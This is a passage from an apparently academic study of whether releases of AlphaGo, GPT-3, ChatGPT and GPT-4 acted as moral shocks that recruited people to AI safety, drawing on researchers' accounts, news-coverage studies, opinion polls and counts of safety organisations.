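OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and then let outsiders use the model through a service with a waiting list. Unlike AlphaGo, GPT-3 had no match for people to watch, and its audience was researchers, programmers and people who read their posts.

People moved by GPT-3 were surprised by how little OpenAI had changed from GPT-2. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*), Connor Leahy described GPT-3 as a very large neural network trained on the simple task of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. GPT-2 was a smaller network trained on the same task. Yet GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable code, although nobody had trained it separately for those jobs. If size alone had produced those abilities, a bigger model might do much more, and any company with enough money could build one. Plenty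 of informed people disagreed. In a 2020 article, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti called GPT-3 an extraordinary piece of technology that was about as intelligent as an old typewriter.

Leahy is the best-known person whose career in AI safety is linked to GPT-3. He helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, in July 2020, and in March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. There is very little shock in his account of how EleutherAI began. He told the Open Source Initiative that everyone was "bored to tears, stuck at home" during the pandemic, and that he was spending time on a chat server for people interested in machine learning when a paper came up.

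The group's first project was to build its own version of GPT-3, which it eventually gave away. Someone morally shocked by GPT-3 would surely not start with that project.

He had also come to AI safety before GPT-3. According to *Connor Leahy*, an encyclopedia entry, he reproduced GPT-2 in his dormitory room in 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. The topics in The Gradient Podcast's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* are, in order, his excitement about GPT-2, discovering AI safety, copying GPT-2, deciding whether to release it, and GPT-3. If he told the story in that order, he came to the subject through GPT-2, an earlier and less famous model. He had also met at least one OpenAI employee during the GPT-2 affair, so he was not a stranger by 2020.

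GPT-3 may have made the matter more urgent for him. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes a November 2020 panel he appeared on, called "AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm". In AI safety circles, a fire alarm is an event after which it becomes respectable to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person in all areas. Such an event alerts people to a danger without showing them who is responsible for it.

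Jeremie Harris, a Canadian physicist turned entrepreneur, is a better candidate for someone GPT-3 recruited. Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris* describes his first company, SharpestMinds, as a marketplace where people found mentors in AI. After GPT-3 came out, he told an interviewer in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, he and his colleagues thought the principle behind it might extend far enough for them to expect "a radical acceleration in AI capabilities". He founded an AI safety start-up, Mercurius, with his brother Ed, later co-founded Gladstone AI, and went on to brief officials in several governments. According to SuperDataScience's *AGI*, GPT-3 stood out for him because one system showed a range of abilities and something like general reasoning.

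His account meets two of the criteria for a moral shock, since he names the event and acted soon after it. It is less clear whether he was a stranger to AI safety. He ran an AI business and hosted a podcast about AI, so he may well have known safety researchers by 2020, and he made the move with his brother. He describes an assessment in which he and his colleagues looked at a technical result, drew a trend line and decided to work on where it led. He expresses no indignation, but he was speaking to a news site as the head of a firm that advises governments and may have had reasons to sound calm.

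Other people who understood models like GPT-3 reacted by building more of them. Dario Amodei helped create GPT-2 at OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reports that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model, and that in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. The company has since raised billions of dollars from Google, Amazon and others. Unlike Leahy or Harris at the time, Amodei did object to something about his employer, but he already knew the safety argument as an insider long before GPT-3 and didn't need a release to learn of it.

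### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three veterans

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free to use, on 30 November 2022. Pedersen (2024) notes in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* that it gained a million users within days. Much of ChatGPT was familiar to people who had used GPT-3, but most other users had never typed a question into a machine and read a plausible answer. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023.

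In the following months, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter said they had changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that all these systems use. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines that drew many people into AI.

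Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 and gave many interviews. He was unusually specific in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), saying it had "shocked" him that PaLM, one of Google's large language models, could explain jokes. He concluded that machines might have a much better form of intelligence than ours. The most famous convert of the ChatGPT period was thus moved by a model other than ChatGPT, one that the public could not use at the time and that he saw because he worked at Google.

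His accounts of the change's timing differ. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views. Time describes a "slow eureka moment" that lasted through February 2023. In his New York Times interview, he said the change had come the year before. All three could be true if he reconsidered his views over several months, but a researcher who wanted a single date for the change would have to choose one.

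The New Yorker reported a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom at a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When the reporter asked whether people could control it, he compared the question to asking if a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biology, but less intelligent things otherwise have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Eight years later he repeated the argument to Lazarus, including the example of the mother and baby, but he now expected AI in "maybe 20 years, maybe five".

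So Hinton had heard the case for worry from its best-known advocate at least seven years before he acted on it. He also talked regularly to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, who he said was "quite concerned". On the strict definition, Hinton had network ties and so was not a stranger.

Bengio has described his change of mind at greater length and more carefully than the others. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he wrote that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give to neural networks. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years,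 with 90 per cent confidence. His concern "gradually grew" through the winter and spring.

He too had met the argument before. Around 2019 he read the manuscript of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of advanced AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't taken in what it meant for himself and his career. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. ChatGPT made him feel the force of reasons he already knew from the book, much as the vegans McDonald studied had put information about cruelty aside until it came back to them.

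Hofstadter's account is the most emotional. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that he thought about it practically every day, and that it terrified and depressed him. He had once assumed that AI would take hundreds of years and would approach the human mind without ever reaching it.

But ChatGPT comes last in his list of causes. He began with Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, followed by the programs that beat the best Go players, machine translation, and finally systems that answer hard questions and write poetry. He is the only one of the three to mention Go in these accounts, and even for him it was one step among several.

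His fear was also much older than the interview. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, was in the room in May 2014 when he told about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified. By then, a program that composed music had frightened him most. When he lectured at the Eastman School of Music in New York State, a pianist played one of the program's imitations of Chopin alongside a real mazurka, and many of the faculty mistook the imitation for Chopin. He had also spoken at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run, as a reader recalls in a comment on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the post that brought the 2023 interview to wider notice.

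Of the three, he comes closest to Jasper's idea of an offended sense of how things should be. He told Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about. In 2014 he had people to blame, those who were rushing ahead, and several of them were sitting in front of him. By 2023 he was saying "we" instead. He told Kim that we may already have set the forest on fire, and that he did not think there was any way of going back. Goodwin and Jasper warn that dread can paralyse people, which describes him rather well.

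### How far to trust famous witnesses

Reporters wanted dramatic changes of mind and sometimes exaggerated the ones they found. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said it. Time reports that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but by his own account he first used it to look for bugs. Hinton told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, but Hofstadter, in the interview with Kim, quotes him as saying that part of him regretted all his life's work.

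That summer, Hofstadter told Kim that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, and he warned elsewhere that it would be a deep mistake to treat machines as reliable authorities. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports both statements. They are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would misunderstand what troubled him.

These men are a poor sample for judging whether AI breakthroughs recruited strangers. All three had heard the argument and met people who made it. Two had built the technology, so they were more like reactor designers at Three Mile Island than families living nearby. Newspapers printed their accounts because they were already famous, and nobody interviewed the thousands of researchers who used ChatGPT that winter and went back to work. Their accounts can't show how common such changes of mind were,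 or whether they happened to people without these ties.

It does show that hearing the argument had not been enough. Hinton had known it for at least seven years and Bengio for about three, and each moved only when he saw what a machine could do. Their stories are better evidence that a capability jump can move people than a stranger's would be, because a stranger might have been moved by hearing the argument for the first time rather than by the event.

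Less famous people tend to give more mundane and mixed reasons. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) explains why he left robotics for the safety team at Google DeepMind after eight years. He needed a change. The kind of machine learning he liked had gone out of fashion in robotics, and software agents were starting to look more real than robots. Safety research was also no longer too theoretical for him. He had first thought of moving three years earlier, after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, but then his team won a puzzle competition and had to write the next year's puzzles. He also had connections in effective altruism from an "effective altruism phase" between about 2015 and 2018.

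If a questionnaire had asked Irpan which event made him switch, he might well have ticked ChatGPT, but the answer would have been nearly useless. Wang, who had been learning about the subject for four months, mentions the urgency of the alignment problem as a motive in *My thoughts on AI and personal future plan*. A jump in AI capabilities is well suited to making people feel that time is short.

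### The events against the definitions

Set beside the two definitions from the sociology of protest, the three events come out like this.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | GPT-3 (2020) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2022–23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden? | Yes, though insiders were surprised in January and the public in March | Yes, to people who followed the field | Yes to the public, less so to insiders |
| In public view? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, more than any earlier AI system |
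| Felt as a wrong? | No | No | By some, after months of thought |
| Blamed on someone? | No | No | On the AI labs, from March 2023 |
| A harm to those who reacted? | To the pride of Go players | No | To some teachers and writers |

AlphaGo and GPT-3 were surprises, but neither moral shocks nor suddenly imposed grievances, judging by the people who reacted to them in print. ChatGPT comes closer to a suddenly imposed grievance, at least for certain occupations. Pedersen argues that university teachers had to adapt to a technology that its makers had to some extent imposed on them. In one poll she cites, 30 per cent of college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A lecturer who received many suspiciously fluent essays in January 2023 had a real complaint about something imposed from outside within a few weeks.

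The lecturers' complaint was about cheating and the teaching of writing, however, and the natural place to raise it was a faculty meeting. A lecturer could hold it for years without thinking about whether machines might escape human control. The people who did think about that had not been harmed by AI, and two of them, Hinton and Bengio, had done very well out of it.

ChatGPT qualifies as a moral shock only with the help of the months that followed, when people began to say who was at fault.

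### From news to accusation

Before GPT-4 came out, Tristan Harris (no relation to Jeremie) and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning group, and were behind *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media that reached 100 million people. According to The Singju Post, which transcribed the talk, they argued that AI companies were caught in a race to deploy their products without adequate safety measures. Described this way, the release of a new chatbot is news about how people are behaving as well as what machines can do.

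In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and said the labs were locked in an out-of-control race. They wanted governments to force a pause if the labs would not stop. About 1,400 technology leaders signed early on, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

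In about a page, the letter contained everything activists usually have to supply: a danger, a group of people responsible for it, something for them to do and a deadline. But the accusation was unclear, because the letter addressed labs in general and one of its most famous signatories, Elon Musk, launched his own AI company a few months later.

Bengio told WNYC Studios that he signed because the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast, so in his case the capability jump led to the accusation. Hinton thought a pause had no chance because China would not join one.

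At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the second document, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete lists Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories, followed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the heads of other leading labs.

The sentence itself contains no accusation, and a reader could take it as a request for more funding. The signatures made it incriminating, because nobody could now say that the companies were unaware of the danger. The pause letter had accused the labs of racing, and now their chief executives had acknowledged the danger and gone on building. Pedersen describes the effect on the public as a crisis of credibility, with scientists, inventors and chief executives all voicing alarm and mistrust about their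 own products.

The heads of the labs would not have accepted this reading. They would have seen the statement as a responsible act by people who thought that somebody was going to build these systems and that it had better be somebody careful. Hinton similarly defended his own career with what he called the standard excuse, that if he hadn't done the work somebody else would have.

### Does a changed forecast count as a moral shock?

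The most serious objection to using Jasper's theory here is that a capability jump is an epistemic shock, which changes what a person expects without showing that anyone has done wrong. If an engineer discovers that a bridge is weaker than everyone thought, drivers will be alarmed and some will take another route. They will be outraged only if they learn that the company running the bridge knew about the cracks and kept collecting tolls.

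Most of what the witnesses say fits the first half of that story. Yudkowsky wrote about trend lines, and Jeremie Harris about what to expect. Hinton shortened his forecast from "no sooner than 2070" to 5 or 20 years, and Bengio shortened his from "decades to centuries" to much the same. Hinton also made a point of not blaming Google, his employer. He told Lazarus that Google had behaved very responsibly by not releasing its chatbots, and that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had then left it no choice. He also told Lazarus he was leaving partly because he wanted to praise Google and would be more credible from outside. Brown reports that two days after the news of his resignation, Hinton told an audience that Google had done nothing wrong and that such competition was inevitable under capitalism. In an interview reprinted by Technology Times, the journalist concluded that, on Hinton's account,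 humanity could sleepwalk into catastrophe "without anyone involved acting maliciously at all".

According to the theory's account of blame, a catastrophe caused without malice is unlikely to recruit many people, because they may fear it but have nobody to protest against.

The reply is that the forecast matters because nearly everyone already thinks it wrong to expose others to a serious chance of death without asking them. That standard had nothing to apply to while the machines seemed fifty years off, but once they seem five years off, people can object to continuing to build them. Jasper conceded that moral shocks activate values without changing them, and a new forecast can do that as well as a photograph can.

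Some people find even low probabilities intolerable, which supports this. Irpan once worked through a list of questions to estimate the odds that AI would wreck everything, and got about 2 per cent. He thought that was enough to deserve his attention. Bengio later said, in an interview that Wiblin published, that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly "is not acceptable to me". People who were only updating a forecast would find a 98 or 99 per cent chance of escape fairly comforting, but "not acceptable" is a judgement about what risks anyone may take with other people's lives.

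Bengio's essay goes further and assigns blame. He came to believe that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that "we are – myself included until now – racing ahead" regardless. He was shaken by the question of whether his own work matched his values, and he thought about his 20-month-old grandson. This is a moral shock by any reasonable reading, and it accuses the person who feels it. The animal-rights research gives reason to think such shocks usually fail, since Mika's students lost interest in advertisements that accused the viewer. Bengio similarly thinks his colleagues will tend to brush the thought aside or look for comforting arguments, as he was tempted to do himself.

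Irpan's post makes a milder complaint, aimed at the industry. He used to think that putting AI products in customers' hands while the stakes were low would be good for safety. After watching this happen with ChatGPT, he decided that people wanted the best models too badly to do due diligence. His complaint is about how people behaved, and the models' capability matters only because that was what people wanted.

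Knowing recklessness was already on record in 2015, which is a problem for the view that it is itself the shock. At the Royal Society that year, Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker printed the remark and noted that Robert Oppenheimer had said much the same about the atomic bomb. Hinton's admission that he was pressing on with something he expected governments to abuse caused no scandal, presumably because he had also put advanced AI as far off as 2070.

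Developers' conduct outraged few people while the danger seemed remote, as did AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 while nobody was accusing their developers of anything. By the spring of 2023, the danger seemed closer and developers' conduct was in question. Hinton and Bengio could judge the machines for themselves, so they changed their forecasts first and turned to the moral questions afterwards. Someone with no technical background would more likely have started with the moral questions, after reading that a scientist who had helped invent the technology had left Google to warn people about it, and only then wondered what a chatbot had to do with the end of the world.

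## News coverage and public opinion around the releases

Most people who learned in 2023 that a famous scientist feared AI learned it from the news. Researchers have since counted the articles and scored their language, and pollsters have asked the public the same questions about AI year after year. If the releases shocked the public, both coverage and opinion should have changed abruptly around them, and at least some of the change should have concerned right and wrong.

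### Six times as many articles

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mention AI, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. They come from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The paper's summary reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its own counts show a little over a sixfold rise, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Even that may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The rise was still very large, and only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch.

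They then ran software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, a theft or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings roughly tripled as a share of all labels. Two of the researchers read 400 of the sentences with danger-related labels. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after.

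The increase in the number of articles mattered more than the change in their content. By these figures, the 18 sites together published about 50 articles a month that touched on danger before the launch and about 377 afterwards. If the share of articles that touched on danger had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317.

Much of the danger was everyday, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences about vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled. Artificial general intelligence came up in about 1.9 per cent of AI articles in both halves of the year, but as coverage grew, the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, or roughly one per site per month. Someone reading the news at random was therefore nearly seven times more likely to come across the idea than before.

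Ryazanov and colleagues avoid saying that ChatGPT caused the change in language. The half-year they studied after its launch also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out just before the period ended. They found more quotations and more mentions of executives and politicians after the launch. Warnings may have increased because the chatbot alarmed reporters, or because well-known people had started issuing warnings and reporters covered them. A comparison of two half-years can't distinguish between these explanations.

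### The first thirty days

The results differ over a much shorter period. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Paluch, 2026), scored the positive and negative wording of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. It compared the trend in the 30 days before each release with the trend in the 30 days after for GPT-1 (an early OpenAI model from June 2018), GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

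The tone of news coverage clearly worsened only after GPT-3. It had been level or rising slightly, then fell by about 0.03 standard deviations a day. Tone did not change overall after ChatGPT, but its trend became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones.

GPT-3 is unlikely to have upset journalists more than ChatGPT did, because hardly anyone outside the field noticed it. Paluch's window for GPT-3 centres on 28 May 2020, three days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and a few months into the pandemic. Articles about police facial recognition, for instance, could easily have become more negative that June regardless of GPT-3.

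His null result for ChatGPT has weaknesses too. He tested only whether the slope changed, so he could have missed a sudden drop on launch day that then persisted. His search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which excludes articles that mention only ChatGPT. His study period also ends on 30 December 2022, when many people had not yet heard of ChatGPT. His result and that of Ryazanov and colleagues can both be right if the alarming coverage built up over the following spring.

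Alarm about AI also looks less remarkable when compared with other news coverage. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to judge the tone and lesson of articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, about 33 per cent of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 per cent of a comparison group on other subjects. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from the other regions, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone.

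"Greed" and "exploitation" were among the words that set the North American lessons apart. Both are accusations, which Jasper's theory requires. Piper and Pearman did not check whether the words became more common after ChatGPT came out.

### Right and wrong in the headlines

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues searched 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. Headlines about AI contained it at levels comparable to headlines about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, two technologies that many people oppose on moral grounds.

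It is less clear whether moral language jumped when new systems came out. In one version of their preprint's summary, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues report surges after the launches of OpenAI's ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E. Another summary of the same four studies omits this finding. They may have cut it for space or because they came to doubt it, so it is weak evidence.

The researchers also asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 per cent opposed AI outright, depending on the use. In an earlier version of the study, they wrote more plainly that most participants did not oppose using AI.

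Most opponents said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Psychologists treat this as a sign of moral conviction, because someone who objects to a tool because of its errors should stop objecting once the errors are gone. People's answers about different uses of AI were also correlated, as if each person had one general attitude to AI and applied it to every use.

Some Americans, then, hold the kind of standard that a capability jump could offend. The surveys don't show that any release gave them this standard, because there is no matching survey from before ChatGPT. If Jasper is right that shocks activate values people already have, that gap matters less, and the more useful evidence would be whether the same people became more willing to act. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues returned to some of their participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which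 using AI would have benefited them. Each additional standard deviation of moral objection in the earlier survey was associated with 42 per cent less use of AI.

That is an impressive link between an attitude and behaviour over a year and a half, but the behaviour was abstaining. Refusing to use a chatbot is more like giving up meat than going to a protest, because a person can do it for years without meeting anyone else who does.

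### A Dutch panel in 2023

Most of these studies measure what journalists wrote. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, and analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about it from the same months.

They were looking for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate in which people grow hostile to something and exaggerate its threat. A moral panic involves a whole society, whereas a moral shock happens to an individual. But a country with many morally shocked people should show at least some signs of a moral panic.

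In the Netherlands, awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56 per cent at the start of the year to 88 per cent in the autumn. The true autumn figure was probably a bit lower, since this was an online panel, respondents learned from the survey that ChatGPT existed, and the researchers removed anyone who claimed to have heard of it and later said they hadn't. Over the same months, the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

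Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT also rated its effect on society from 1, for worse, to 7, for better. The averages in the four rounds were 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59, so Dutch respondents were mildly pessimistic throughout. The lowest average came in March and April, when GPT-4 and the pause letter were released. The dip may reflect a brief shock, but it could equally reflect people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and were answering for the first time. Dubèl and colleagues modelled the change within individuals and found that views became slightly more favourable.

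They also linked each person's reading habits to what the newspapers had printed. People with more exposure to coverage of ChatGPT heard of it sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, their statistical model predicts that 54 per cent of people with high exposure would do so by the next round, compared with 45 per cent of people with low exposure. But people whose usual papers were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more negative themselves.

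The link is based on the newspapers people said they usually read, which are a poor guide to the articles they actually read. The panel also has no data from before the launch. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that a panic may not have come yet. Earlier technology panics were often about children, and few children may have been using chatbots much in 2023.

### American opinion from 2021 to 2026

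Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since before ChatGPT's release whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The percentages below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
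| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, and concern was one point higher than a year earlier. By August 2023 it had risen another 14 points, and it has stayed within two points of that level since.

This looks like a real jump. Concern had grown by about one point in the 13 months to December 2022, and at that rate it would have grown by perhaps another half a point by August. (The 2021 question had slightly different wording, so the earlier trend is only a rough guide. It would have to be wildly wrong to account for 14 points.)

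But the launch can't have worried Americans in the way a moral shock is supposed to, by making people recoil at the news. The news may have travelled slowly, as it did in the Netherlands, and Americans became worried as they found out what chatbots could do. Or the warnings of spring 2023 may have worried them. Pew didn't ask this question between December and the end of July, so both explanations fit its numbers equally well. The Dutch survey used a different question, but its results make it harder to treat lasting alarm as the natural response to hearing about a chatbot.

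Concern rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be sampling error alone. On this measure, the change after ChatGPT was about seven times as large. However, the latest survey took place before the warnings and incidents of autumn 2026, so the comparison leaves out any effect they had.

Although the total was flat, concern also moved in opposite directions in different age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 29 per cent in December 2022 to 42 per cent in 2023, slipped to 39 per cent in 2024, then rose eight points in each of the next two years to 55 per cent. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

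Jobs seem to be a large part of young adults' worry about AI. In 2024, 61 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the share was 73 per cent. Fear for one's livelihood is a grievance, but one that builds over two years is not sudden in the sense Walsh meant.

### How a trend comes to look like a jump

Crediting an event with a change in opinion requires knowing how fast opinion was already changing. That takes at least two polls before the event and one soon after it, all using the same question. Few series of polls about AI meet this standard.

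Pew Research Center found that the share of all adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, with no reading in between. The rise could have happened in a single week after an announcement, or gradually, at about a third of a point a month. With only two readings, nobody could disprove a claim that it was caused by almost any event in those 22 months.

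Joining different polls into one trend is worse. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters said in January 2026 that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for February. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in a poll on 9–11 May. On a chart, these would look like an eleven-point rise in four months.

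The apparent surge probably reflects differences between the polls. Fox polled registered voters and asked about the use of AI, while Pew polled all adults, asked about its advance and recorded 16 per cent as not sure. When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents said AI was advancing too quickly, so the overall figure was below 71 per cent. Americans may have become less worried about AI over those three weeks, but the difference in wording more likely explains the lower figure.

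Concern rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, and nearly all of the rise happened in under eight months. A reader who sees only those two figures could make the opposite mistake and assume a steady climb of three points a year.

There is no comparable series for AlphaGo. Pew first asked its question more than five years after the match. The closest substitute is a group of older newspaper studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues, several of which date a steep rise in AI coverage to between 2014 and 2016. In one, by Brantner and Saurwein, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018, two years after Lee Sedol lost. So coverage was already rising before the match and kept rising afterwards, and most of these studies found it favourable. Any jump in public alarm that AlphaGo caused seems to have gone unrecorded.

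### Why concern is not recruitment

Fourteen percentage points of American adults is more than 30 million people. If one in a thousand of them had joined a campaign or retrained to work on AI safety, there would have been more than 30,000 newcomers by the end of 2023. The polls don't show whether any did, because they measured opinions, and even near Three Mile Island the great majority of people who opposed reopening the plant joined nothing.

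Surprise is also common among people who have no complaint. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people often get over a wrong forecast. Saying that AI is advancing too quickly comes closer to judging that somebody should slow it down. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63 per cent said this, but the survey also found that Americans were using chatbots more than ever.

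People who worry about AI may also not be worried about the problems AI safety groups work on. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so someone who answers "more concerned" may be thinking of cheating on homework, a voice-cloning scam or the loss of a call-centre job. They could reasonably conclude that a group trying to prevent human extinction has nothing to offer them. News coverage after ChatGPT's release probably encouraged that conclusion, since it was much more about fraud and cheating than about general intelligence.

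News coverage could still have helped recruitment by telling people where to go, which many residents near Three Mile Island had not known. But after ChatGPT's release, reporters turned increasingly to people in charge. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research finding that industry dominated news about AI while activists, academics and the general public got less attention, and they think ChatGPT made this worse. A worried reader in the spring of 2023 could probably have learned the name of OpenAI's chief executive much more easily than the name of a group to join.

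## Counts of AI safety organisations, staff and papers

The AI safety field has never been big enough to absorb 30,000 worried Americans. McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. ChatGPT's release could have caused that growth, or the growth could have continued an earlier trend.

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and guessed each one's full-time-equivalent staff from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. About 600 people did technical research on AI systems, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Technical staff grew by an average of 21 per cent a year from 2010 to 2025, slowly at first and much faster from about 2020. The number of non-technical staff grew faster from around 2023, although a straight line fits the whole period well.

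### New organisations by year

McAleese also gives a founding year for each organisation. The last column below counts an organisation once even if he lists it as both technical and non-technical.

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical | Both, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
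| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 | 7 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly have inspired the 14 technical organisations founded that year. Only ten were founded in 2023. Some of the 15 founded in 2024 may be a delayed effect, since a person moved by ChatGPT in January 2023 would have needed time to find colleagues and money. But the yearly number had already tripled between 2020 and 2021, to nine. If any release caused the growth in technical organisations, GPT-3 is a more likely cause than ChatGPT. Even so, the largest of the nine is Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI and were not strangers to AI safety.

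New governance and advocacy organisations did appear faster after ChatGPT. Four of the organisations in that column are duplicates: Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Britain's AI Security Institute are also on the technical list, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, is listed under 2024, when it turned to advocacy. Without these four, the counts still rise, from two in 2022 to six in 2023 and ten in 2024.

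The dates are unreliable. McAleese dates ACS, a research group in Prague, to 2023, but he had already listed it in a count from September 2022. He has dated Sam Bowman's group at New York University to both 2020 and 2022. Errors like these move only one or two organisations between years, but the counts are small enough for that to matter.

### Where the extra staff came from

That earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, came out two months before ChatGPT. McAleese found 277 technical and 86 non-technical staff, which he rounded up to 300 and 100. Matching the two lists name by name shows how much of the increase is real growth and how much is due to better searching.

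| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| All staff counted in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| All staff counted in 2025 | 604 | 489 |
| At groups named in 2022: staff then | 197 | 76 |
| At the same groups: staff in 2025 | 223 | 166 |
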